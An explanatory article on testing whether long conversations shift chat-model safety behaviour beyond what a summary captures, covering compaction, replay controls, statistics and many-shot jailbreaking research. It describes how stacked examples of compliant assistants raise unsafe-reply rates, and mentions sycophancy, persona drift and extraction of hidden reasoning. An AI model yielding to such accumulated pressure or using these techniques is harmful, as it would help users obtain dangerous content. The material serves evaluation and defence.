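# Does a long conversation change a language model's behaviour beyond what a summary of it explains?

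## What a chat model carries from one turn to the next

A chat model is a large language model trained to hold a conversation. A user writes a message, the model replies, and the exchange can go on for hundreds of turns. Companies and research institutes test these models for safety, for example by asking for help with a crime and checking whether the model refuses. They often use short prompts because these cost little and make it easy to compare models. Many real conversations are far longer, and a model may behave differently late in a conversation than at the start.

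Suppose a model refuses at turn 3 of a 200-turn conversation to explain how to break into a neighbour's email account, then gives the instructions at turn 200. A tester wants to know whether the last request would have produced the same reply on its own or after a one-paragraph summary of the conversation. If so, the tester can leave out the earlier turns and run thousands of short tests at low cost. If not, short tests will miss failures that real users meet. The answer depends on what the model itself carries from one turn to the next, which is simpler than chatting with it suggests.

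### From transcript to reply

The transcript is the full text of a conversation so far: system instructions, user messages, model replies and the results of any tools, such as a web search. Before each reply, software splits this text into tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word. The model is a function with a very large number of fixed parameters, called weights. It takes the tokens so far and returns a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the function again, until it draws a token that marks the end of the reply.

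If *c* stands for the tokens that the model receives, *θ* for its weights and *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ for the tokens of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is

P(*y* | *c*) = p_θ(*y*₁ | *c*) × p_θ(*y*₂ | *c*, *y*₁) × … × p_θ(*y*ₙ | *c*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁).

A chat model calculates the probabilities for its next token from its weights, the tokens it has received and the tokens of its reply so far. Nothing else from earlier in the conversation enters the calculation. Training sets the weights, and an ordinary conversation does not alter them.

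Special tokens divide the transcript into roles. The system role holds the developer's standing instructions, the user role holds what the person typed, the assistant role holds the model's earlier replies, and the tool role holds the output of programs the model has called. Providers differ somewhat, and Anthropic's interface puts tool results inside user messages. The labels are part of the input, so if a developer writes a sentence under the assistant label, the model has no separate record showing that it didn't write it.

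OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for developers who use its models through a programming interface (API), describes each request as "independent and stateless". To continue a conversation, the developer sends the earlier user and assistant messages again along with the new one. OpenAI can also store the history and attach it automatically, but it still bills all the earlier tokens as input at every turn, because the model has to process them again. With this automatic method, a developer message at the start stays in the stored history, but instructions in the request's separate instructions field apply to that request only. This matters for anyone reconstructing a conversation, because a rule set in that field at turn 1 is absent at turn 2 unless the developer sends it again.

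The context is the text the model receives when it writes its next reply. It may be the whole transcript or a shortened version, and its maximum size is called the context window. OpenAI defines the window as covering the input, the output and any reasoning the model writes before its answer. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had a window of 128,000 tokens. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) used models with windows of between 400,000 and one million tokens.

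Servers store intermediate results so that they don't have to reprocess the whole transcript for every new token. At each layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, which it uses to draw on that token when processing later ones. In the standard design, a token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they stay the same as the conversation grows, and the server can keep them in what engineers call the KV cache. The tokens determine everything in the cache, so a server that deletes it can rebuild it from the same text.

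### Why an exact replay gives the same distribution

In an exact replay, a tester gives the model the same context again, word for word, and draws a fresh reply. With the same weights and the same sampling settings, every factor in the formula above has the same value as before, so the new reply comes from the same probability distribution as the old one. (Servers process many requests together, and the grouping can change the last decimal places of a calculation, so in practice the match is very close rather than perfect.)

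The reply itself can still differ, since each draw is random. If the model in the example had a 30% chance of giving the instructions at turn 200, a single replay would end in a refusal seven times out of ten, and the tester might wrongly conclude that the original failure was a fluke. Ten replays would all end in refusals only about 3% of the time. Testers used to reduce the randomness by setting the temperature to zero. This parameter controls how often the software picks a token other than the most probable one. *Thinking*, Anthropic's developer guide to the reasoning of its Claude models, says that the newer ones can be run only at the default temperature. For those models, repeated sampling is the only way to estimate the distribution. According to the same guide, the settings for reasoning and effort become part of the prompt, so a tester who replays a conversation at a different effort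 level also changes the context.

Any lasting effect of a conversation must therefore lie in its text. Two hundred turns of pressure may change a model's behaviour a great deal, but only through the tokens they leave in the context. Nothing like fatigue or resentment builds up outside that text. If a tester typed the same 200 turns into a file and submitted them in a single request, with the same role labels, the model would be in the same position as after the real conversation.

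A summary is a different sequence of tokens from the conversation, and the formula does not imply that the two lead to the same probabilities, even if a human reader would judge that they convey the same information. Whether they do has to be tested, and the answer depends on which summary the tester uses.

### What can persist outside the visible text

The argument assumes that the tester has the complete context and the same model. In commercial products either assumption can fail.

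Hidden reasoning is the most common reason. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the providers do not show it in full. Anthropic returns at most a summary written by a different model, along with an encrypted copy of the full reasoning for the developer to send back with the next request. Google's *Thought signatures* describes a similar arrangement for Gemini. Earlier reasoning that remains in the context is input to the model like any other text, but the tester's record does not include it in full.

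Some models keep their reasoning from earlier turns, while others discard it. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, the GPT-5.6 models by default keep whatever earlier reasoning is available, while previous models discard it. Among Claude models, Opus from version 4.5, Sonnet from version 4.6, Haiku 5.5 and the Fable and Mythos models keep it, while older ones keep only the reasoning from the current turn. Suppose a model concludes in its hidden reasoning at turn 40 that the user is probably a security professional. If the model keeps earlier reasoning, that conclusion stays in the context and can influence every later reply. Otherwise it is gone by turn 41, even though the visible transcript may be the same in both cases.

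Since 2026 the providers have also tied this reasoning to the exact text that came before it. *Preserved thinking*, an Anthropic support article, explains that a user could get Claude to print its encrypted reasoning by editing the earlier part of a conversation, and others could then use that reasoning to train a competing model. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and for newer accounts on several other models, a request with an edited history now returns an error unless the developer agrees to have the affected reasoning removed. From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI also removes reasoning that follows an inserted or rewritten passage, though deleting a whole item does not by itself cause reasoning to be removed.

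The change was meant to curb copying, but it complicates safety research. A tester who rewrites the message at turn 10 to test its effect may also strip the reasoning from later turns, and a difference in the final reply could then come from either change. Removing the hidden reasoning from both versions would make the comparison fair, but the tester would then be studying a context that no user had. On four of the current Claude models, the reasoning can be used only by the account that produced it or a linked one. In any other account, Anthropic drops it and continues without an error, so an outside tester can't exactly replay a user's troubling conversation even with a complete copy.

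The model can change partway through a conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a developer guide with the same title as the support article, lists several ways this can happen without any action by the developer's code, including a router that picks a model for each request and a fallback to another model after a refusal. The fallback model cannot use the reasoning of the model that refused. Fallbacks complicate the study of refusals because a conversation in which the assistant first declines and then helps may look like one model giving in to pressure when in fact a second model, with different weights, wrote the later reply.

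Saved memories are easier to understand, but a tester can miss them just as easily. Some chat products store facts about a user and insert them into later conversations, so a chat that seems new already contains text from old ones. Developers can build the same thing. OpenAI offers a conversation object that an application can reuse across sessions and devices. The testing framework of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, can warn a model to save material to a memory tool before older text disappears, as UK AISI's *Compaction* explains. In each case the earlier conversation still affects the model through text, so the tester has to know that the text was there.

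The last exception is internal state that a system keeps after deleting the text that produced it. Recurrent architectures such as Mamba update a fixed-size state as each token arrives, instead of looking back over all the earlier tokens. Replaying the same tokens from the same starting point rebuilds the same state. But if a system keeps the state and deletes the old text, the state can carry traces of words that are no longer in any transcript. Something similar can happen with an ordinary model when a server saves memory by discarding the KV cache entries for old tokens and keeping the later ones, because the later entries were computed partly from the discarded tokens.

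### Compaction

Long conversations eventually outgrow the context window. To make room, compaction replaces the older parts of a transcript with a shorter version, usually a summary written by a model. It is especially common in agents, models that carry out long tasks by calling tools repeatedly. Salle and colleagues note that a single run of some agent tests produces several hundred thousand tokens on average.

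They also describe the usual procedure, in which the program that runs the agent counts tokens and asks the model to summarise its progress when the count reaches a set share of the window, typically 90–95%. The program then discards the old context and starts a new one from the summary. AISI's framework has a default threshold of 90%. Other systems use a fixed number of tokens. For example, a version of Anthropic's *Compaction* from earlier in 2026 gave a default of 150,000 and a minimum of 50,000, well below the window of Anthropic's largest models. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* gives another reason for summarising besides limited space, which is that the quality of replies declines as a conversation grows.

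Providers now offer several forms of the procedure. A developer using Claude can request a summary at any point, have the server write one when the conversation reaches a set length, or use separate software to write it, and can keep the most recent turns word for word. If the conversation grows long again, the next summary also covers the previous one. Some systems use simpler rules alongside summaries. OpenCode, the agent program that Salle and colleagues used, can replace old tool results with a short placeholder. Anthropic's *Context editing* offers a way to clear such results on the server before the prompt reaches Claude, so the developer's copy of the conversation no longer matches what the model received.

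A summary leaves things out, sometimes including the rules a user set at the start. What it keeps depends partly on the instructions for writing it. Anthropic's published default prompt was to include anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." That list is sensible for finishing a task, but it doesn't mention earlier refusals, the tone of the exchange or how hard the user had been pushing, all of which a safety tester would want to preserve.

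Developers cannot check what some forms of compaction preserve. OpenAI returns an encrypted item that carries the earlier state forward and is "not intended to be human-interpretable". A post on the company's developer forum, *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, quotes an earlier version of the documentation, in which OpenAI said it kept the user's messages word for word and replaced the model's replies, tool results and reasoning with one encrypted item. In such a case, a tester can read all of the user's messages but cannot see what the model retained about its own answers.

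Replaying all 200 turns of the conversation may therefore be the wrong test. If the product compacted the history at turn 150, the model at turn 200 received a summary and some recent turns. A full replay would give it a context it never had, and might produce a refusal that the real user did not get. The tester first has to establish what was in the context when the model gave the bad reply.

### Which behaviours count as safety-relevant

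A long conversation can change many things about a model's output, including its length and accuracy, but only some of these changes matter for safety. The clearest example is a model agreeing to help with serious harm when it would refuse the same request in a fresh conversation. The opposite change also matters, because a model that starts refusing harmless requests after a long argument has become less predictable.

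A second kind of behaviour is agreement with false claims, which researchers call sycophancy. A model may correctly tell a user that a drug combination is dangerous, then accept that it is safe after the user insists several times. The model may also stop obeying standing rules, such as an instruction not to delete files without asking, even though nobody has cancelled them. Finally, the assistant may depart from the character that the company trained it to show. In this persona drift, its usual manner and stated attitudes change during a conversation. For instance, an assistant that normally encourages a distressed user to seek help may begin to endorse the user's delusions.

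Much of the most carefully controlled research on long conversations measures task performance, such as whether a model solves a programming problem or answers a factual question correctly. These results are evidence about whether conversation history can change a model's output at all, but they are weaker evidence about safety, because a model can lose track of a calculation over many turns and still refuse a dangerous request as firmly as at the start.

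## What would count as an effect the summary does not explain

A tester who has chosen a behaviour to watch, such as giving instructions for breaking into an email account, can compare how often a model shows it after the full conversation and after a summary. Let *H* be the transcript, *S*(*H*) a summary of it, *r* the final request and *b* the behaviour. P(*b* | *H*, *r*) is then the probability that the model shows *b* when its context is the transcript followed by the request. It is the sum of the probabilities of all the replies that count as *b*. The summary is sufficient for *b* if

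P(*b* | *H*, *r*) = P(*b* | *S*(*H*), *r*).

If the two sides differ, the difference is the residual history effect:

Δ = P(*b* | *H*, *r*) − P(*b* | *S*(*H*), *r*).

The effect, Δ, can be positive or negative. If *b* is an unsafe reply and Δ is positive, a test that uses the summary will miss a problem that real users encounter. If Δ is negative, the summary introduces a problem, for instance by leaving out a user's instruction not to delete files without asking.

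The definition applies to one behaviour, one request and one conversation at a time. The same summary may be sufficient for refusals but not for tone, or for a request about email but not for one about drugs. Averaging over many conversations can hide effects that the summaries don't explain. If replacing each conversation with its summary raises the rate of unsafe replies by 20 points in half of all conversations and lowers it by 20 points in the other half, the average change is zero, even though the summary is insufficient in every case.

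When a model writes the summary, its text can vary from one run to the next. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that the length and content of summaries become less stable as the context grows. A tester can measure the effect relative to one fixed summary, or average it over several summaries generated the same way. The results can differ, because averaging evaluates the way of summarising rather than one particular summary.

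### Why the effect is always relative to a summary

The size of the unexplained effect depends on the summary. A summary that reproduced the whole transcript would leave no unexplained effect, by definition, and an empty one would leave everything the conversation contributed unexplained. Real summaries fall between these extremes, so a better summary can shrink the unexplained effect even if the model and the conversation stay the same.

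*Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?* (Hayashi and Shin, 2026) tested how much of the benefit of a full conversation history a summary preserves in personalised advice, measuring accuracy rather than safety. Models were given 180 synthetic histories, averaging about 157,000 characters, and had to pick which of four replies best suited the user. GPT-5.6-terra chose correctly 20.0% of the time with no history and 43.3% with the full history. A summary of about 2,000 characters raised its accuracy to 36.7%, which is 72% of the gain, and one of about 8,000 characters raised it to 43.3%, the same as the full history. For Claude Opus 5.5, the longer summary increased the share of the gain recovered from 61% to 87%. Each accuracy figure is uncertain by about seven points either way, so the exact match is partly luck, but a researcher who had tried only the short summary would have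 attributed to the full history an effect that a longer summary mostly reproduced.

The longer summary matched the full history only on average. In 30 of the 180 cases the user had asked the assistant to forget a preference, and in those cases the longer summary scored 33.3 points below the full history. It often kept the preference but left out the request to forget it. Slightly better results on the other 150 cases offset this in the average. This failure is the study's most safety-relevant result, since a request to forget something is a standing instruction.

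An effect "beyond the summary" is therefore always an effect beyond a particular summary, and a better summary might remove it. But if a tester keeps rewriting a summary until it produces the behaviour as often as the full conversation does, the summary may work only for that conversation. In the extreme case, the tester could write that the assistant is about to comply, which would reproduce the behaviour without explaining it. It is safer to write the summary without looking at the final reply, and to test any improved method of summarising on conversations that weren't used to improve it.

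### Order effects and hysteresis

An order effect is a difference in behaviour between two transcripts that contain the same turns in a different order. For example, a user might claim to be a security professional before asking how to break into an account, or only after a refusal, and the model might respond differently in the two cases. If both orders lead to the same summary but to different rates of unsafe replies, the summary must be insufficient for at least one of them. A summary that records the order could still be sufficient for both. *KVMem* (2026), a paper on agent memory, argues more generally that two histories can share one compact version, and that a later question may depend on exactly what distinguishes them.

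Hysteresis is a failure to return to the original behaviour after the cause of a change has gone. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) measures it as the extra probability that a model gives to a user's wrong answer after the user has withdrawn it, compared with a conversation in which the user never suggested it. A summary can fully explain hysteresis, because a summary that mentions the wrong answer and its withdrawal may incline the model towards that answer as much as the full transcript does.

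### The comparison conditions

A model may behave differently when given the full transcript rather than a summary for several reasons, including the length of the context, its subject, the model's own earlier replies and chance. Researchers separate these causes by changing what comes before the final request.

| Condition | What comes before the final request | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
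| Exact replay | The same transcript, word for word | That the difference is only chance |
| Summary replay | A named summary | That the facts in the summary are enough to produce the behaviour |
| Single-turn replay | Nothing, or all the user's information in the same message | That the request would produce the behaviour without a conversation |
| Filler control | Uninformative text with the same length and turn structure | That length alone produces the behaviour |
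| Shuffled or unrelated history | The same material in a scrambled order, or a different real conversation | That any realistic history would do the same |
| Neutralised replies | The user's messages, with a placeholder for each earlier reply | That the model's own earlier words make no difference |

Single-turn replay can be done in two ways. Sending only the final request shows the effect of the whole conversation. Sending all the user's information in one message shows the combined effect of dividing it into turns and of the model's replies in between.

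The filler control is easy to over-interpret. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied persona drift in long coding sessions by comparing real sessions with Lorem-ipsum-style filler that had the same number of characters and the same turn structure. Models departed from the assistant's usual manner more often after the real sessions, for example by naming a favourite programming language, although the size of the shift depended on which model graded the replies. Length alone could not explain the shift. But scrambled sessions and sessions from unrelated work shifted the models' manner about as much as the true history did, so the cause was the presence of real coding work in general rather than the course of a particular session. With only the filler control, the researchers could have mistaken this general effect for an effect of the particular session.

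Ding and colleagues also asked each test question in a copy of the session and then discarded the copy, so that one question and its answer would not become part of the context for the next.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested neutralised replies in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. They replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write the final reply again. Because this also makes the context much shorter, they ran a second version that repeated the word to match the original length. They measured scores on tasks such as programming and arithmetic, so the results are evidence about whether earlier replies matter at all, but provide little direct evidence about refusals.

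### What a replay leaves out about the user

All of these conditions keep the user's messages as they were or remove them, but in a live conversation the user would have reacted to the change. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their effects "exclude later user adaptation".

Suppose that at turn 50 a model agreed to explain how password resets work, and the user built on this for the next 150 turns. A tester replaces the agreement with a refusal, replays the user's later messages and finds that the unsafe reply at turn 200 becomes less common. This shows that the words of the agreement influenced the final reply, but not what would have happened if the model had refused. The real user might have given up, or might have tried a more effective approach. The replayed messages may also no longer make sense, because at turn 51 the user thanks the assistant for an explanation it never gave.

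A simulated user can react to the changed conversation, but simulation introduces its own errors. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) tested programs that imitate a coding agent's recorded user when replying to a different agent. The best simulator scored 53.2 out of 100 for similarity to the real user's replies on a single turn, and 44.9 over three consecutive turns. It also tended to ask for work the real user had never requested, such as another round of checks. If similarity falls this much in three turns, a simulated user is weak evidence of how a person would have behaved over the next 150 turns.

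Replay with fixed messages can still show whether the text now in the context changes the next reply. To find out whether a safer reply at turn 50 would have led to a safer conversation, researchers need live users or a simulator they have checked against live users.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester takes one long conversation that ended in an unsafe reply and samples 200 new replies in each of three conditions.

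| Context | Unsafe replies out of 200 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 60 | 30% |
| One-paragraph summary | 24 | 12% |
| Final request alone | 8 | 4% |

The full conversation raises the rate by 26 points, from 4% to 30%. The summary reproduces 8 of those points, and the other 18 are the residual history effect.

To see how much of this could be chance, the tester needs the standard error of the difference, which measures how far it would typically move if someone repeated the experiment. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas for tests of language models. For two rates from separate samples, the calculation is

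SE = √(0.30 × 0.70 / 200 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 200) ≈ 0.040.

The residual effect is 18 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10 to 26 (1.96 standard errors on either side), so chance is not a plausible explanation.

The tester then rereads the transcript and adds a fact that the summary left out, "the assistant has already agreed to help". She samples another 200 replies, and 56 of them (28%) are unsafe. The model, transcript and request are the same, but the residual effect has dropped from 18 percentage points to 2, so most of it came from that one missing fact.

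The 2-point difference does not show that the new summary is sufficient. The standard error is now about 4.5 points, so the interval around the difference runs from about −7 to 11 points. The data are compatible with a remaining effect of 10 points, more than half of the original effect, and also with the summary making the model less safe than the transcript does.

More samples would narrow the interval, but the number needed rises quickly as the difference gets smaller. To detect the difference between 30% and 25% in 80% of experiments, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference, the tester needs

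*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.75) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250

replies per condition. The original gap between 30% and 12% needs only about 76. A true difference of 2 points, between 30% and 28%, needs about 8,100. If the transcript is 100,000 tokens long, 1,250 replays of it come to 125 million tokens of input, so small residual effects are expensive to rule out in exactly the long conversations where people most want to know about them.

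To show that a summary is good enough, a tester should decide in advance how large a gap would matter, then collect enough samples to rule out a gap that large. Ding and colleagues did this when they tested whether compaction changes an assistant's manner, using a margin of 0.08 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Hayashi and Shin set no margin, and they caution that "on par" in their paper means only that the differences were small and not statistically significant.

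### The noise floor

The simplest way to avoid mistaking chance for an effect is to run the exact replay twice. Both batches are run identically, so any difference between their results is noise. With a true rate of 30% and 200 replies in each batch, the two rates will typically differ by 3 or 4 points, and in one case out of 20 by more than 9. This variation is the noise floor, and the 2-point gap in the example is well below it. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) counts a difference as an effect only if it exceeds the spread of identical repeats.

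Most of this noise comes from the random sampling of tokens. Testers can reduce it by setting the temperature to zero, where the provider still allows this, but Miller advises against it because it changes what they are measuring. If a single token determined whether the model refused or complied, a model with a 30% chance of complying would always refuse at temperature zero, and so would one with a 12% chance. The test would miss the 18-point effect, but users would still encounter it at the normal temperature. When the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, researchers can read its probability instead of sampling. This doesn't work for long replies, or when the model reasons before it answers.

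Setting the temperature to zero does not remove all the variation. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

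The differences come from the way servers group requests into batches. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the size of the batch affects that order. Since batch size depends on how busy the server is, the same request can produce slightly different probabilities at different times. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one is ranked first, and the rest of the reply depends on that token. After the lab rewrote the calculations so that the order no longer depended on batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate speed test, the new version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

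Fixing the random seed does not remove the variation in token probabilities between runs, because the seed controls only the draw of tokens, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), this variation is negligible for tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. A model with a substantial chance of either refusing or complying falls in the sensitive range. An exact replay captures both this variation and the randomness of the draw, so the tester does not have to estimate them separately.

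Grading also adds noise. Testers usually have another model label each reply as safe or unsafe, and *Beyond Leaderboards* reports one test in which such a judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of items when it graded them again at temperature zero. If two exact replays differ by far more than sampling and grading can explain, something else has probably changed, such as the version of the model behind the interface. Alternating between the conditions, instead of finishing one before starting the next, keeps such a change from affecting only one of them.

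Replaying a conversation exactly does not show how much a model's behaviour varies with wording, and a summary rewords what it keeps. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran three models ten times each on 150 tool-calling tasks at temperature zero. Only 0.7% to 2.7% of the tasks changed between success and failure across these identical runs. They then made harmless changes to the prompts, such as removing extra spaces or putting neutral labels around the request. The spread of differences between versions was 11 to 58 times as large as the spread between identical reruns. Average accuracy hardly changed, because the edits mostly altered which tasks the model solved.

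These were tool-calling tasks, and the ratio may differ for refusals. But the result means that an 18-point gap between a transcript and a summary could come partly from wording. To check, a tester can write several summaries with the same content in different words and compare their rates. If the rates range from 8% to 27%, the gap is weak evidence that the summary is missing facts.

### Many samples from one transcript

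The interval of 10 to 26 points in the worked example applies to one conversation. Another 10,000 replies would let the tester measure the effect in that conversation almost exactly, but would not show how common such effects are. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a paper on the use of language models in psychology, warns against the similar mistake of treating repeated replies to one prompt as if they came from separate participants.

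Miller's formulas make the reason clear. Suppose a tester takes *n* conversations and samples *K* replies per condition from each. The variance of the average residual effect, which is the square of its standard error, is approximately

(*τ*² + *σ*² / *K*) / *n*,

where *τ*² is the variance of the true effect between conversations and *σ*² is the sampling variance of the difference within one conversation. More replies per conversation reduce only the second term. More conversations reduce both.

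Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the true effect varies between conversations with a standard deviation of 20 points, and that the average rates are those in the worked example. With 20 conversations and 200 replies per condition from each, the tester collects 4,000 replies per condition and can estimate the average effect to within about 9 points. With 200 conversations and one reply per condition from each, the estimate is slightly more precise, though the tester collects only 200 replies per condition.

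The error can be large. When Miller corrected for many questions in a reading test sharing the same passage, the standard error tripled. Zhou and Wen (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models on 99 programming problems, five times with each of two prompts. An interval that treated every run as independent was about half as wide as it should have been for predicting performance on new problems. Repeated runs could narrow the correct interval by at most 23%. Both studies measured task performance, but the same calculation applies to unsafe replies.

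Experiments on long conversations are especially likely to reuse a few transcripts, because real ones are hard to obtain and easy to replay. A study with thousands of replies may therefore rest on a handful of conversations, and how far its result generalises depends on the number of conversations.

### Can a short summary always be good enough?

Adding one line to the summary removed most of the gap in the worked example. Whether a short summary can always be fixed this way depends partly on how many different things a later request might need from it. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, August 2026) treats this question mathematically, describing compaction as a game between an algorithm that shortens the conversation and an adversary that chooses what comes next.

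In the Context Selection Game, the conversation is a set of items, such as decisions, error messages and instructions. The algorithm keeps some items, up to a total size budget, and discards the rest. Then a query arrives, and the algorithm gets a score between 0 and 1 for how well the remaining items answer it. This corresponds to software that drops old messages or tool results. In the Context Generation Game, the algorithm can write any message that fits the budget, including words that appear nowhere in the conversation. A second function, in practice the model that reads the summary, then answers the query from the message alone. In both games, the algorithm must choose what to keep or write before the query arrives.

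The main theorem of Tirmazi and colleagues links the second game to a well-studied problem in computer science. Alice knows the conversation, Bob knows the question, and Alice may send Bob one message. The problem's one-way communication complexity is the smallest number of bits she can send that lets Bob answer with at most a given error. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that this number equals the size in bits of the smallest summary that achieves the same error. The two are equal because any method of writing and reading summaries is also a strategy for Alice and Bob, and vice versa. Decades of results on one-way communication complexity therefore apply to summaries.

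Some of those results are discouraging. Suppose an agent has noted which *N* software packages a project uses, out of *U* possible ones, and the user may later ask about any package. To answer every such question correctly, the agent must be able to recover the whole list from the summary, which therefore needs at least *N* log₂(*U*/*N*) bits. For 1,000 packages out of a million, that is about 10,000 bits, however the summary is worded. The theorem also shows that, for one family of problems, a written summary needs *n* bits, while selecting items needs *n* log₂ *n*. With 1,024 items, the written summary needs 1,024 bits and the selection needs 10,240.

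The researchers also tested a real product, Anthropic's compaction service. They put 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens, into the context of Claude Opus 4.8 and had the service summarise them. The instructions said that the only later questions would be whether a given address was on the list. Half of the 200 test questions concerned addresses that were on it. Using the summaries, the model answered 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5% of the questions wrongly in three runs, which is no better than guessing. With the full list in context, it answered 2% wrongly. The summaries described the kinds of addresses on the list, such as imitations of PayPal's website. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for storing approximate lists, would have been wrong about a third of the time if it were the same size as the summaries. The test covers one service and one unusually demanding task, but it shows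 that a summary can accurately describe the kinds of things in a history while preserving almost none of the details.

The theory has acknowledged limits. It describes the information a summary must contain, not whether a real model could write or use the best possible summary. It covers a single compaction, while long sessions go through many. It also assumes that whoever chooses the query has not seen the summary, so the theorem does not cover a user who can read the summary and look for its gaps.

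A larger limitation for safety is that the games score answers to questions, whereas the definition of sufficiency concerns behaviour. A summary can lose nearly all the information in a conversation and still be sufficient for a refusal if the refusal depends on only one or two facts. In the worked example, the line about the earlier agreement carries about one bit in the theorem's sense, the answer to a yes-or-no question, but it accounted for 16 of the 18 missing points.

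Even a summary that keeps all the information may not produce the same behaviour. In the theory, a complete third-person account of a conversation is equivalent to the conversation itself, because Bob can be any function of the message, including one that reconstructs the conversation perfectly. A chat model is one particular function, and it may respond differently to the account than to its own earlier turns.

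## How behaviour changes as examples pile up in the context

Researchers can test whether a history changes a model's behaviour by adding the history in equal pieces and measuring the behaviour after each one. In many-shot prompting, they do this by filling the context with example exchanges, or "shots", in which an assistant behaves a certain way, then adding a new request and checking whether the model continues the pattern. If the assistant in the examples complies with requests it should refuse, the results show how the chance of an unsafe reply varies with the number of unsafe examples.

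### The many-shot curve

Anil, Durmus and colleagues measured how behaviour changes with the number of examples, up to several hundred, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024). (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its safety training taught it to refuse.) They shuffled the examples, formatted them as a dialogue, added the final request and sent everything as a single query. The model had written none of the assistant's replies in the dialogue.

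The researchers mainly tested Claude 2.0, a 2023 model. Five examples had no effect on it, while 256 consistently produced the unsafe behaviour. On one set of harmful requests, the rate of unsafe replies was still rising when the prompt reached nearly 70,000 tokens. The researchers also asked five models yes-or-no questions that test for traits such as psychopathy, and about 128 examples were enough to make all five give the harmful answers.

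Counting unsafe replies reveals little when they are very rare, because a rise from one in a million to one in ten thousand won't show up in a few hundred samples. Anil and colleagues therefore also read off the probability that the model assigned to a particular unsafe reply. They used its negative log-likelihood, −log P, which is zero when the model is certain to give the reply and grows as the reply becomes less likely. Averaged over many requests, it followed a power law in the number of examples, *n*:

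−E[log P(unsafe reply | *n* examples)] = *C* × *n*^(−*α*) + *K*

*C* sets how unlikely the reply is at the start, and *α* sets how quickly more examples make it more likely. If *K* is zero, the curve is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, so researchers call *C* the intercept and *α* the slope. If *K* is above zero, the curve levels off, and no number of examples would make the reply certain.

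The probabilities below use invented numbers. The unsafe reply is the single word "yes", and *K* is zero.

| Examples | *C* = 8, *α* = 0.5 | *C* = 16, *α* = 0.5 | *C* = 8, *α* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.00001% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 16 | 14% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 64 | 37% | 14% | 5.9% |
| 256 | 61% | 37% | 14% |

Doubling *C* quadruples the number of examples the model needs to reach any given probability. Halving *α* has a much larger effect in a long context, raising the number needed to reach a 37% probability from 64 to 4,096.

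Ordinary safety training mostly made an unsafe reply less likely when the context held no examples. Anil and colleagues tested supervised learning, in which a model imitates good replies, and reinforcement learning, which rewards them. Neither reduced the slope, the rate at which unsafe replies became more likely as examples were added. Training the model specifically to answer many-shot prompts safely also failed once the prompts were long enough. Schaeffer, a co-author, writes that fine-tuning only increased the number of examples needed for the attack to work. Modifying the prompt worked better, and in one case cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

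The same law held for harmless tasks such as trivia and common-sense questions. Anil and colleagues suspect that the attack relies on in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. If so, the attack would be hard to remove without making the model less useful. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had steeper slopes.

### Can training flatten the curve?

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, found the same kind of curve in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. They then fine-tuned it on about 4,000 conversations, both ordinary chats and many-shot prompts that ended in a safe reply, and this time the slope changed too. On prompts whose examples showed an assistant insulting the user, the slope went from −0.013 to 0.001, so further examples no longer made an insult more likely. On one set of harmful questions, the slope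 was flatter but still negative after training, at −0.011, so the risk still grew with every example.

With 48 examples, about as many as fit in the context, the original model was highly susceptible and the fine-tuned one almost never failed. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that failures on that set of harmful questions would return at around 256 examples, but they could not check because this would take about four times the context they had. Their result contradicts the earlier finding that training does not change the slope, but it comes from one small model and fairly short histories.

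They also tested a defence that removes the special role tokens from user input, so the examples are no longer marked as genuine assistant turns. This flattened the slope for all three sets of harmful questions, but not for the insults. Anil and colleagues, by contrast, found that changing the role labels shifted the intercept but barely affected the slope. Both studies found that the labels matter, and a third-person summary removes them from everything it covers.

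### One safe example at the end

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, studied how two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, represent a harmful request as examples accumulate. A model represents each token internally as a long list of numbers. The researchers took the list for the request's last token and plotted it on a two-dimensional map built from harmful and harmless requests shown on their own. The request lay among the harmful ones after one example and among the harmless ones after 16. Its positions after 2, 4 and 8 examples fell between those two, in order.

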